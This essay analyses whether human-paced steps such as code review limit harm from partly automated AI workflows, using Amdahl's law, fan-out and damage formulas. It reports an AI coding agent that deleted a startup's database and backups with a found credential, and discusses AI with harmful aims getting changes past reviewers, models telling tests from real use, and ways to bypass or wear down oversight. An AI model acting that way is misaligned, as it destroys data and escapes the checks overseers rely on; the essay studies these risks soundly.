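# Serial bottlenecks as a natural brake on harm from partially automated workflows

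## What the claim says and which kinds of harm it covers

Many workplaces now use partially automated workflows, in which AI does some of the steps between a request and a finished result and people do the others. Some of these steps are serial, meaning that they cannot start until an earlier step ends, and later steps must wait for them. A serial step that goes only as fast as a person can read, decide or act limits the speed of the whole job, however fast the AI does its part. Computer engineers call the arithmetic behind this limit Amdahl's law. The claim is that human-paced steps may limit the harm that people and AI systems can do together, just as they limit what the two can produce.

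Suppose a software team releases ten changes to its product a week. One programmer writes each change, and another reads it, accepts it or sends it back, and releases it to users once accepted. The team then gives the writing to an AI system that can draft a hundred changes a week. The reviewer can read at most twenty, so the team now releases twenty, twice as many as before, and the other eighty drafts wait. Review has become the bottleneck, the step with the least capacity, which sets the pace of the whole process. It is also a human check, a human-paced step at which a person can refuse to let work go further.

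Now suppose that one released change in fifty does serious damage, either through a blunder or because the AI has a harmful aim. The old team released one such change every five weeks, and the new team releases two. If all hundred weekly drafts went straight to users, there would be ten every five weeks. The limit on releases therefore seems to limit damage too, even if the reviewer never recognises a harmful change. Any harmful changes that the reviewer does recognise and reject reduce the total further.

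Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a real case similar to this example. Code output per engineer at the AI company had grown 200% in a year, review had become a bottleneck, and reviewers skimmed many proposed changes instead of reading them closely. Anthropic responded by having a group of AI agents search each change for bugs, though a person still approves it.

### A strong version and a weak version

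The strong version of the claim says that human-paced steps set an upper bound on the rate of damage. If so, we can calculate the worst case from the reviewer's capacity. At twenty releases a week, damage would be at most about twice the old level, whether the AI drafts a hundred changes or a million. A single route around the reviewer is enough to refute this version of the claim.

The weak version is that human-paced steps slow some kinds of damage for as long as people still do those steps. This is much harder to refute but less useful, because it does not specify which kinds of damage are slowed, by how much or for how long, and a great deal of fast damage could still occur elsewhere.

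*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) comes closest to stating the claim in print. It models a task as a chain of small decisions. A share of these are novel, meaning the AI cannot infer what the person wants from what it has learned, so the person has to supply the answer. The person also has to inspect at least part of the output. Human effort therefore grows roughly in proportion to the size of the task. A better AI reduces the effort per decision, but the growth stays proportional as long as any novelty or inspection remains.

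Liang concludes that a misaligned AI could not quickly develop new capabilities, because developing them is serial work, and that there would be warning signs. But the bottleneck does not slow the use of existing knowledge, because applying known cyberattacks, biology and manipulation techniques is routine for an AI. This amounts to the weak version of the claim, with a distinction between new and existing knowledge.

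Even the reassuring half of the claim is weaker than it looks, because Liang assumes that a person's intentions drive the work and leaves an AI with its own goals outside the model. Such an AI would not wait for anyone to specify what to do, so the human effort that slows ordinary work would no longer slow it. The reassurance would then depend on discovery being serial, but a serial step need not be slow. Liang notes that a system thinking a hundred times faster than a human researcher could compress a year of serial insight into a few days. In the software team, the reviewer's human pace causes the delay, and the fixed order of the steps only passes it on.

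An older argument resembles the strong version. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It holds that a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability in nearly every domain, could threaten humanity only after people had built it, given up control of the resources it depends on, automated the whole economy, given it access to weapons, and failed to switch it off. People could intervene at each of these points, so they can prevent the disaster.

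Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later points would help, because a system of that kind could make money on financial markets, persuade people, break into networks and store copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. They find the decision to build it a more promising place to stop, but stopping there requires people to recognise the danger in time and agree to hold back. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading laboratory joined. The brake described by the speed claim requires neither recognition nor agreement. A reviewer who reads twenty changes a week limits releases to twenty a week, even if nobody has noticed a danger or agreed to hold back. But like the later points, review can be bypassed, since a reviewer cannot slow changes that are never submitted.

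### A brake that nobody designed

The brake is natural in the sense that nobody designed it to limit how fast an AI could do harm. The team introduced review to catch bugs, and the speed of review depends on how fast people can read code. The brake exists because automation is incomplete. AI took over writing the code before it took over approving it.

A designed brake is a rule or device created to slow or stop harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Share prices plunged suddenly in the Flash Crash of 2010, and automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. New curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast.

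The difference matters to anyone relying on the brake. An exchange wants its circuit breaker to work and can test it, but the software team loses output to its slow reviewer every week and has good reason to speed up that step, as Anthropic did for its own engineers. A natural brake is also not deliberately placed. It occurs wherever AI is still weak or an organisation still requires a signature, and the worst harm may bypass those steps.

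### Who means harm, if anyone does

The reviewer may be a safeguard or only a delay, depending on where the fault lies. AI researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what people intend, but they differ over whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses "misaligned" only for an AI that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent.

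The broader term "misaligned human-AI hybrid" means people and AI systems working as one unit whose combined behaviour is harmful, whether the fault lies in the AI, the people or their incentives. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort risks partly by which actor has bad intent. The same question separates three kinds of hybrid, in which the reviewer plays very different roles.

**A misaligned AI among honest people.** Here the reviewer wants to prevent harm. The delay limits how many harmful changes can go out, and the reviewer can stop some of them altogether by refusing them. How many they stop depends on their attention, and the evidence on attention is not encouraging. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In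 another experiment that they cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login process of a live service. Anthropic's AI reviewers flagged the line, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed it.

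A reviewer under pressure can also weaken both protections at once. Someone who skims forty changes instead of reading twenty catches a smaller share of the harmful ones and releases more changes in total.

Plain mistakes mostly belong in this group too. Shah and colleagues treat them separately from misalignment because the AI does not know it is causing harm. Their example is an agent that overloads a power line without knowing the line needs maintenance. For an honest reviewer, the practical difference is that an AI making a mistake is not trying to get it past the review.

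**A malicious person using AI.** Shah and colleagues call this misuse. In this case, a criminal takes the place of the honest team, has an AI write attack code, and reads each program before sending it out. The reading takes as long as before and still limits the number of attacks, but it no longer serves as a safety check. The criminal discards code that fails and releases code that does damage, so careful review makes the harm worse. A better-aligned AI does not solve this problem by itself. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on what its title calls the alignment tradeoff, links the danger of AI that escapes human purposes to the danger of AI that serves a person whose purposes are catastrophic.

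**An organisation with harmful incentives.** Suppose the software company earns money from every minute people spend in its app. The AI drafts features that keep people there, the reviewer finds no bugs, and the company releases them. Users are worse off even though everyone involved did honest work. Shah and colleagues call risks structural when harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, so that changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a precedent. Competition from TikTok pushed rival companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and they faced less pressure to make their products safer because harm was hard to trace to a particular product. Slow review gives outsiders more time to notice such harm, but the reviewer hasn't been told to reject features that cause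 it.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* argues that large systems whose goals clearly differ from human goals already exist and seek power, and that people and organised groups keep the resulting problems more or less under control. Corporations are a fair comparison, but our experience of them comes from organisations in which people did most of the steps, so it is weaker support where AI does most of them.

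A single case can combine these faults. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The equivalent in the software team would be a corrupt reviewer. Releases would still be limited to twenty a week, but nobody would be left to refuse them.

### First reasons for and against

The best initial reason to believe the claim is that harm, like benefit, comes mainly from using AI, and organisations adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor have made the fullest case for this argument. They cite a study which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They add that electric power took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners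 first had to rearrange their buildings and their work around it.

They also apply this reasoning to misalignment. Organisations hand over consequential decisions only after a system has proved itself on lesser ones, and financial controls and safety rules add further protection. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. On this view, the software team would stop using an AI that slipped harmful code into early releases before it could do much more harm.

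The reasoning depends on bad behaviour showing up early. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected until after release. They also report that 30% of US workers were using general-purpose AI in December 2024 and 46% about half a year later, which is hard to square with slow adoption. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the premises that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress.

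The best initial objection to the claim comes from Kapoor and Narayanan themselves. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They therefore use speed limits to explain why AI changes the labour market slowly, and argue separately that the danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society can withstand attacks.

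The software team's reviewer therefore controls only one of several paths to damage. A criminal with an AI can attack the finished product from outside without submitting a change for review. An AI agent that holds the passwords to the live servers could alter those servers directly. Bengio and colleagues point out that because such agents act on their own, people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm. A path to damage that avoids the human check is a bypass, and the strong version of the claim fails wherever a fast bypass exists.

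Attackers still face other kinds of slow steps. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how as well as information, and they recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders. Unlike the criminal reading attack code, a supplier who screens those orders can recognise a dangerous request and refuse to fill it.

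## How one slow step limits a whole process

The idea that human-paced steps could limit harm starts from arithmetic about output. When a technology speeds up only part of a job, the rest takes up a growing share of the total time, so speeding up the same part further saves less and less time.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a software change takes 6 hours to write and then 4 hours for a person to review and release, or 10 hours in total. An AI system takes over the writing and does it ten times faster. Writing now takes 36 minutes, but review and release still take 4 hours, so the whole change takes 4.6 hours. The process is about 2.17 times as fast as before.

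To put this generally, let p be the share of the original time that goes to the steps the AI speeds up, and let s be the factor by which it speeds them up. If the original job takes one unit of time, the other steps still take 1 − p, while the AI's steps shrink from p to p/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speedup of the whole job, S:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Courses such as Saylor Academy's teach Amdahl's law in this form. In the example, p is 0.6 and s is 10. As s grows without limit, p/s shrinks to zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which here is 2.5. The first tenfold gain in writing speed saved 5.4 hours, and further gains can save at most the remaining 36 minutes. Cutting the human part from 4 hours to 2 would save more time than that, reducing the total for the change to 2.6 hours and raising the speedup to 3.85.

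Amdahl (1967), an IBM computer designer, made this argument against colleagues who expected the next great advances to come from linking many processors. About 40% of the instructions computers executed in everyday use were for managing data. That share had barely changed in ten years, and the work seemed to require sequential processing. Amdahl thought a specialised system might halve the share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Halving it would leave 20% of the work serial, which limits the speedup to 1/0.2, or five times, the lower end of the five-to-sevenfold ceiling Amdahl gave. Engineers would therefore waste effort on parallel processing unless they also sped up sequential processing by nearly as much. The paper contains no equations, and the formula used here is a later restatement of its argument.

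### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one piece of work takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of pieces finished per unit of time. The speedup of 2.17 in the example is an improvement in latency, and throughput may change by a quite different amount.

A reviewer who works 40 hours a week and spends 4 hours on each change can pass at most 10 changes a week, however many an AI writes. Before the AI was introduced, a programmer writing for 40 hours a week finished about 6.7 changes, so writing was the bottleneck and the reviewer had time to spare. An AI that writes ten times faster produces about 67 changes a week, but releases rise only to 10, a gain of about 50%, because review is now the bottleneck.

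Amdahl's formula also leaves out waiting time. If the AI keeps drafting 67 changes a week, the review queue grows by 57 a week, and a change that joins the queue at the end of the first week waits almost six weeks for review. Unless the team tells the AI to draft less, faster drafting means the typical change is finished later.

Ten reviewers working side by side can pass 100 changes a week, given enough drafts. Parallelization, which means doing many pieces of work at once, raises throughput tenfold here but doesn't reduce latency, because each change still takes 4.6 hours even if it never waits.

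Throughput limits how many damaging changes can reach users in a week, while latency sets how long the first one takes to reach them. A delay of 4.6 hours offers little protection. The weekly limit is more useful, but an organisation can raise it tenfold by letting nine more people approve changes.

Adding people helps less when the work is a single long chain. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, so extra processors help. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on the others, so extra processors sit idle even if the puzzle takes no more total computation than a batch of easy ones. Reviewing 100 small changes is like solving the batch of easy puzzles, and reviewing one large change whose parts all interact is like solving the hard one. Liu and colleagues caution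 that their result concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and that an approximate answer may be available in parallel even where an exact one is not. Similarly, ten reviewers could split a large change by file and finish sooner, but they would miss faults that arise between files.

### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law describes how much sooner a job of fixed size can finish. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied that people given a more powerful machine usually take on a bigger problem and let it run for about as long as before. A physicist, for example, uses the extra processors to simulate a finer grid.

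Gustafson's group ran three practical applications on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The serial share of the work was 0.4% to 0.8%. For a fixed problem, even shares that small would limit the speedup to between about 110 and 200. The group reached speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 by increasing the size of the problems with the number of processors.

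The calculation begins with the new process instead of the old one. Let q be the share of the new running time that the accelerated part takes up. Without the acceleration, that part would have taken s times as long, so the speedup is

S = (1 − q) + q × s

Suppose the software team still spends 10 hours on each change, with 4 hours of human review and 6 hours of AI writing. At ten times the old speed, the AI produces in 6 hours what used to take 60. The team therefore does in 10 hours what used to take 64, a speedup of 6.4, compared with the maximum of 2.5 under Amdahl's law.

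Shi (1996) argued in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are mathematically identical, and the example supports this. The human part of the larger change takes 4 hours, which is 6.25% of the 64 hours the whole change would have taken under the old way of working. With that share and s at 10, Amdahl's formula again gives 6.4. So the disagreement is about whether the slow part grows when the job does.

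Gustafson could assume that the serial part of a program does not grow with the problem, because it consisted of tasks such as loading the program and moving data in and out, which took about the same time for a large problem as for a small one. Careful review takes longer when there is more to read. For a change ten times as large, a reviewer who reads at a steady pace needs 40 hours, and the AI needs 6 hours to write it. The total is 46 hours, compared with 100 under the old process, so the speedup is back to 2.17.

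Human review therefore limits output only if the amount of review grows with the amount of work. If a person approves a plan once and an AI agent then carries it out a thousand times, the approval takes a fixed amount of time, like the serial work Gustafson described. It barely limits how much the agent can do, including how much harm.

### How many AI jobs one person can run

A person who is waiting for one AI system to finish can start another. Fan-out is the number of AI jobs one person can keep running at once. Let a be the time an AI works alone in each cycle, and h the time the person spends on it in each cycle, giving instructions or checking results. One cycle lasts a + h. In that time the person can give h to each of N jobs before the first needs attention again, so

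N = (a + h) / h

If an agent works alone for 55 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can run 12 such agents at once, a fan-out of 12. In the ten-hour change, the agent works alone for 6 hours (a) and needs 4 hours of attention (h), so the fan-out is 2.5. This equals Amdahl's ceiling because the human share of the time, h/(a + h), is 1 − p, and fan-out is one divided by that share. The limit is therefore the same whether one person runs several slow AI systems at once or works with a single infinitely fast one.

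A large fan-out does not necessarily mean high throughput, however. A fully occupied person completes one cycle every h hours, so throughput is 1/h regardless of a. If the AI in the example becomes ten times faster, a falls to 0.6 hours and fan-out drops from 2.5 to 1.15, but the person still passes 10 changes in a 40-hour week. Agents that need only 5 minutes of attention per cycle allow 480 cycles in the same week, however long they work in between. The human time each cycle takes is therefore a better guide to how fast a person and a group of AI agents could do damage than the number of agents running.

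The formula comes from research on people who direct several robots. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) defines a robot's neglect tolerance as the time it can work acceptably without attention, and interaction effort as, roughly, the time a person needs to deal with it. Fan-out is the sum of the two divided by interaction effort, as above. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) uses a variant, which divides the time a robot stays active after an instruction by interaction time. The two versions agree if the robot keeps working while a person attends to it. If the robot is idle during that time, the variant gives a/h, which is one robot fewer.

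Olsen and Wood tested their version of the formula with groups of eight people who raced to find targets in simulated mazes, each with 18 robots available. With simple robots that stopped at every obstacle, a person kept about 1.5 active at a time. With robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles, a person kept about 5 active, or about 9 in less cluttered mazes. As the formula predicts, fan-out fell when one type of robot was made five times faster, from 4.4 to 1.6.

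They could not measure interaction time directly because most of it is monitoring and planning in a person's head. Instead, they calculated it from the formula and checked whether it stayed the same when the robots changed but the controls did not. It mostly did, except when fan-out was very low. This is decent support for using the formula to compare designs, but weaker support for treating h as a constant that someone could look up.

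The value of h may also rise with the number of jobs. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a person with more robots has to work out which one needs help and then recall what it was doing. They suspected that this recall was the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. If so, a person supervising twenty agents may finish fewer cycles an hour than one supervising five, or may keep up the pace by checking each agent less carefully.

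### Weak links in a production function

So far the slow step has been strictly necessary, and no amount of AI work could replace any of it. Real organisations have some room to substitute. A team with very cheap AI writing might have the AI produce clearer code and better explanations, so that each hour of review goes a little further. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. With AI work A, human work H and equal weights, one standard version is

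Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is final output and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. In this formula, σ is the same for all amounts of A and H. When σ is below one, the scarce input limits output.

One measurement of software work yields an elasticity of 0.25, which gives ρ = (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. When A and H both equal 1, Y = (½ + ½)^(−1/3) = 1. If A then grows without limit while H stays at 1, A^(−3), or 1/A³, shrinks to zero and only the human term remains. Y therefore approaches (½)^(−1/3), which is the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. Unlimited AI work raises final output by just 26%, and doubling AI work is enough to raise it by 21%.

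The table gives the change in final output for other elasticities, with human work held constant.

| Elasticity | AI work halves | AI work doubles | AI work grows tenfold | AI work grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | −39% | +21% | +26% | +26% |
| 0.3 | −38% | +25% | +34% | +35% |
| 0.5 | −33% | +33% | +82% | +100% |
| 1 | −29% | +41% | +216% | no limit |

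An elasticity of 0.5 reproduces Amdahl's law, because with ρ at −1 and weights of p and 1 − p, the production function becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s). An elasticity of 0.25 is stricter than Amdahl's law but less strict than an elasticity of zero, where output equals the smallest input. Amdahl's law is more forgiving than an elasticity of 0.25 because, under Amdahl's law, time saved on one step can be spent on the others. If reviewers can only review and the AI can only write, extra writing mostly piles up.

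Economists have used this idea to help explain why some countries are rich. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the result. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2010 draft, published 2011) treats Kremer's model as the extreme case in which no input can substitute for another, and replaces it with a function whose elasticity of substitution can vary. For example, a textile firm in a poor country may have the machines and the cotton but lack reliable electricity, so its output falls towards what its worst input allows.

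Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same function to AI, with many tasks instead of two inputs. They set the elasticity at 0.3, based partly on a review of earlier estimates. The review puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, which in their model is an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. Some recent estimates are higher, between 0.4 and 0.7. They also note that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US private business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have shifted towards it as it got cheaper, and its share would have grown.

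People disagree about how long the weak links will last. According to Bayesian Investor's critical blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the fastest scenario Jones considers has economic growth reaching 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, because they think machines will take over the remaining tasks sooner. Jones and the blogger could disagree by this much even if both accepted every number in the table.

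The column for halving shows that, at an elasticity of 0.25, losing half of one input reduces output by 39%. An unlimited supply of that input raises output by only 26%. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks", since damage to a single link can cause very large losses. Production depends on every link, so an attacker needs only one to fail. Jones gives the example of a person who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

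### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Amdahl's law takes the human share as given. Liang's model, which the previous section introduced, tries to explain where that share comes from. It splits the human effort H on a task of E decisions into four parts: specifying what the AI should do, checking its output, correcting its errors and breaking the task into pieces. Each part costs some constant amount per decision, so

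H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The letter ν (the Greek nu) stands for the share of decisions that are novel, and the three other terms are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and breaking up the task. Liang rests the model on five assumptions and considers how each could fail:

- Decisions are roughly independent. In practice one high-level instruction can settle many smaller questions, and effort might then grow somewhat more slowly than the task.
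- Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share is constant. Allowing for degrees of novelty would blur the line but leave effort proportional to task size.
- A person has to inspect the output. Automated tests and formal proofs can take over much of this in programming and mathematics.
- The person knows what they want, and the AI has no goals of its own.
- The AI does not learn during the task. If it did, the effort of specifying might grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Liang considers this the likeliest way for the model to fail.

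In this formula, effort stays proportional to the size of the task until all four terms reach zero, at which point the person is no longer involved. Liang calls this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

Errors are one reason that people must keep checking an AI's work. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 36.6% of the time, and at 95% per step, only 0.6% of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch above 80%, a person has to check every 4 steps at 95% reliability and every 22 steps at 99%. Liang stresses that the number of checks stays proportional to the length of the task. But the same formula gives 223 steps between checks at 99.9%, so each tenfold drop in the error rate cuts the human work by a factor of about ten. For a brake on harm, this reduction matters more than the proportionality,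 because a person who has to check only one step in 10,000 hardly slows the process, even though they are still a bottleneck in Liang's sense.

Liang also extends the model to teams, whose members must coordinate and fit their work together. For a task of 5,000 decisions, the fastest team has 100 people without AI and 18 people with agents that are ten times as productive. The shortest completion time falls only from 100 units to 55, because each person's larger output gives everyone else more to integrate. These figures depend on coordination costs that Liang chose for illustration. If they are roughly right, organisations with strong AI will have fewer people on each project, and so fewer who might notice that something is wrong.

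To check the reasoning, Liang simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, with 50 runs for each size and each of four imaginary AI systems. Human effort grew almost exactly in proportion to task size in every case. Liang acknowledges that the simulations do not prove the model. The inputs all but determined the results. For the most capable system, Liang set specification at 0.30 units of effort per decision and checking at 0.02, and the chosen error rates imply about 0.04 for corrections. The simulation returned the sum of these, 0.36. A real test would record how much time people spend on AI-assisted tasks of different sizes and check whether that time grows in proportion to task size.

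Liang's model also covers only mental effort. Laboratory experiments, deliveries and regulatory approvals add further delays, so in some fields the slow part is larger than the model implies.

### The size of the human share

Each of these formulas has a term for the human part of the work (1 − p, h, ν or the weight on H) and treats it as fixed. Amdahl had some reason to do this, because the serial share of computing had stayed near 40% in ten years of records. But two decades later, Gustafson found shares below 1% for other programs on another machine.

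The share has changed much more over time where people do the slow steps. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the US private business sector would have missed 87% of its productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no further tasks. Faster machines on the same tasks contributed little, as the weak-link formula predicts, and most of the growth came from automating steps that people had done. Liang likewise accepts that ν shrinks as AI systems learn and as people turn new problems into familiar ones.

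Good measurements are also scarce. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement". Liang simply picked values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 for ν. Time records would help, but they show how long people currently spend on a step, which may be far more than the step requires. The four hours of review in the example might include one hour of hard thought and three hours spent out of habit.

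When only a small share of the work can't be sped up, a small error in estimating that share greatly changes the maximum speedup. Liang suggests that if 90% of scientific labour is routine, AI could speed up science about tenfold. The limit would be twentyfold at 95% and a hundredfold at 99%, and nobody has measured the share precisely enough to choose between these figures. Worst-case damage estimates based on a reviewer's capacity are uncertain in the same way. If the software team cuts its review time from four hours per change to one, the same reviewer can pass 40 changes a week instead of 10, and the old worst case is too low by a factor of four.

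## When a limit on output also limits damage

A reviewer's capacity limits how many changes a software team can release, but the damage also depends on how many changes are harmful, how many of those the reviewer catches, how much each one costs, and what happens outside review. A simple formula separates these factors. It is an illustration, not an established result, and its numbers are invented:

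D = R × m × (1 − d) × L + B

D is the expected damage per week, in dollars. R is the number of items, here software changes, that go through the human check each week. The harmful share of those items is m, and d is the chance that the check catches a harmful one. L is the average damage from a harmful item that the check misses. B is the weekly damage that comes through paths that bypass the check.

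Suppose a reviewer handles 10 changes a week, 1% of them are harmful, the reviewer catches 80% of those, and each one that gets through costs $50,000. If no changes bypass review, the expected damage is 10 × 0.01 × 0.2 × $50,000, or $1,000 a week. The team would lose nothing in most weeks and $50,000 about once every 50 weeks, when a harmful change gets through.

If the reviewer cuts the time spent on each change from 4 hours to 2, R rises to 20. If rushing also lowers d to 0.5, the expected damage is 20 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 50,000, or $5,000 a week. Output has doubled, but damage has risen fivefold because twice as many harmful changes arrive and each is two and a half times as likely to get through. To keep damage at $1,000 a week, the reviewer would have to catch 90% of harmful changes while reading twice as fast. Hiring a second, equally careful reviewer would also double output, but damage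 would only double.

The team might still choose to hurry. The ten extra changes cause $4,000 of extra damage, so hurrying pays if each extra change earns more than $400. If customers bear the damage, the team gains even if each change earns less.

### What an upper bound requires

The strong version of the claim promises a maximum, and $1,000 a week is only an average. It depends on m, which could change without warning. An AI with a harmful aim could make every change harmful, and the reviewer might miss them all. With m at 1 and d at 0, the formula gives

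D ≤ R × L_max + B

where L_max is the most damage that one item can do. If that is $50,000 and there is no bypass, ten changes a week can do at most $500,000 of damage. This is 500 times the expected figure, so the limit is loose, and it holds only under certain conditions.

A limit on output also limits damage only if three conditions hold. Every harmful path has to go through the check, or B, the damage that bypasses it, could be any size. The damage from each item has to have a maximum. Reviewers also have to stay vigilant under the load. A reviewer who approves changes without reading them can pass far more than ten a week, so human reading speed no longer limits R. Vigilance also affects how far actual damage stays below the maximum.

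### Paths around the check

PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026. An AI coding agent deleted the database and its backups with a single command to the company's cloud provider, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent had access to the company's live systems, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. It was trying to fix a mismatch in login details and used a digital key it had found. The company had not realised that the key allowed deletions, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, which adds that some details come from the chatbot's own account and that the company eventually recovered the data. The command bypassed code review by going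 straight from the agent to the cloud provider, so even a perfect reviewer of code changes could not have stopped it.

If the software team suffers one such loss of $50,000 a year, B is about $960 a week, and total damage nearly doubles. Raising d from 0.8 to 0.9 would save $500 a week, about half as much as closing the bypass.

People sometimes bypass a check because they find it too slow, and the more it limits output, the more reason they have to bypass it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had accepted the risk of letting the agent act without approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user could not make an informed choice.

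### Vigilance under load

The fall in d from 0.8 to 0.5 is invented, but there is a comparable decline in medicine. *Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) examined records of 5,191 colon scans read by seven radiologists at two hospitals. In 12.3% of the first scans of the day, the radiologists reported growths that follow-up tests or surgery later confirmed. For the fifth and later scans, the figure was 7.6%. If patients were equally likely to have growths throughout the day, a radiologist who caught 80% of them at the start would have caught about 49% from the fifth scan on.

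The records cannot rule out that radiologists read urgent cases first, although both hospitals normally worked in date order. Reading speed was less strongly associated with detection. Radiologists who took 16% longer over a normal scan had a detection rate about 1% higher. This suggests that sharing the work among more reviewers may improve d more than asking one tired reviewer to slow down.

The catch rate also depends on how common harmful items are. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching for targets missed 7% of them when targets were present in half the cases, and 30% when they were present in 1%. At those rates, people would miss 3.5 targets per 100 cases in the first condition and 0.3 in the second, so making targets fifty times rarer reduces the number missed only about twelvefold.

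*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that when targets are rare, people mostly keep their ability to tell them from distractors but demand more evidence before reporting one. It cites earlier studies in which radiologists and airport security officers showed the same pattern as novices. Telling people after each case whether they were right can make the problem worse, because they learn that "nothing there" is nearly always correct. These experiments mostly involve searching images, so they are weaker evidence about reading code. But they suggest that a reviewer of a mostly reliable AI may catch a smaller share of its harmful changes because those changes are rare.

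Falling error rates can still reduce total damage. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, tracks court cases involving fake citations and other material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 such cases. The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI models and tools. Someone had to submit each document, so the errors had already got past at least one person.

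That person was often not a lawyer, because most of these cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Hicks also notes that AI's legal mistakes include arguments that quietly hurt the client. A court can discover a fake case by looking it up, but a weak argument is harder to trace to an AI. The falling count therefore shows that m is falling for one easily recognised kind of error.

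*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the loss of scrutiny when AI agents work faster than people can review. Reviewers come to trust the output too much, and repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds that software reviewers tend over time to approve AI agents' code more often and examine it less. Scrutiny can decline for a long time before anything visibly fails. Even after the software team's expected damage has risen fivefold, a harmful change gets through only once every ten weeks on average, so the manager could learn very little about the reviewer from two months without a failure.

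### How much damage one item can do

A refund desk can cap L. If the payment system refuses any refund above $500, one wrong approval loses at most $500. A software change has no such limit. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful changes cost $50,000 each, but the other destroys customer records and costs $10 million. Average damage rises to about $150,000 per harmful change, and expected weekly damage triples to about $3,000.

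The team is unlikely to learn this from experience. At one harmful release every 50 weeks, twenty of them would take about 19 years, and there would still be an 82% chance that none had been the expensive kind. A reliable maximum therefore has to come from how the system works. For example, the team could release each change to a small group of customers and check the results before releasing it to everyone.

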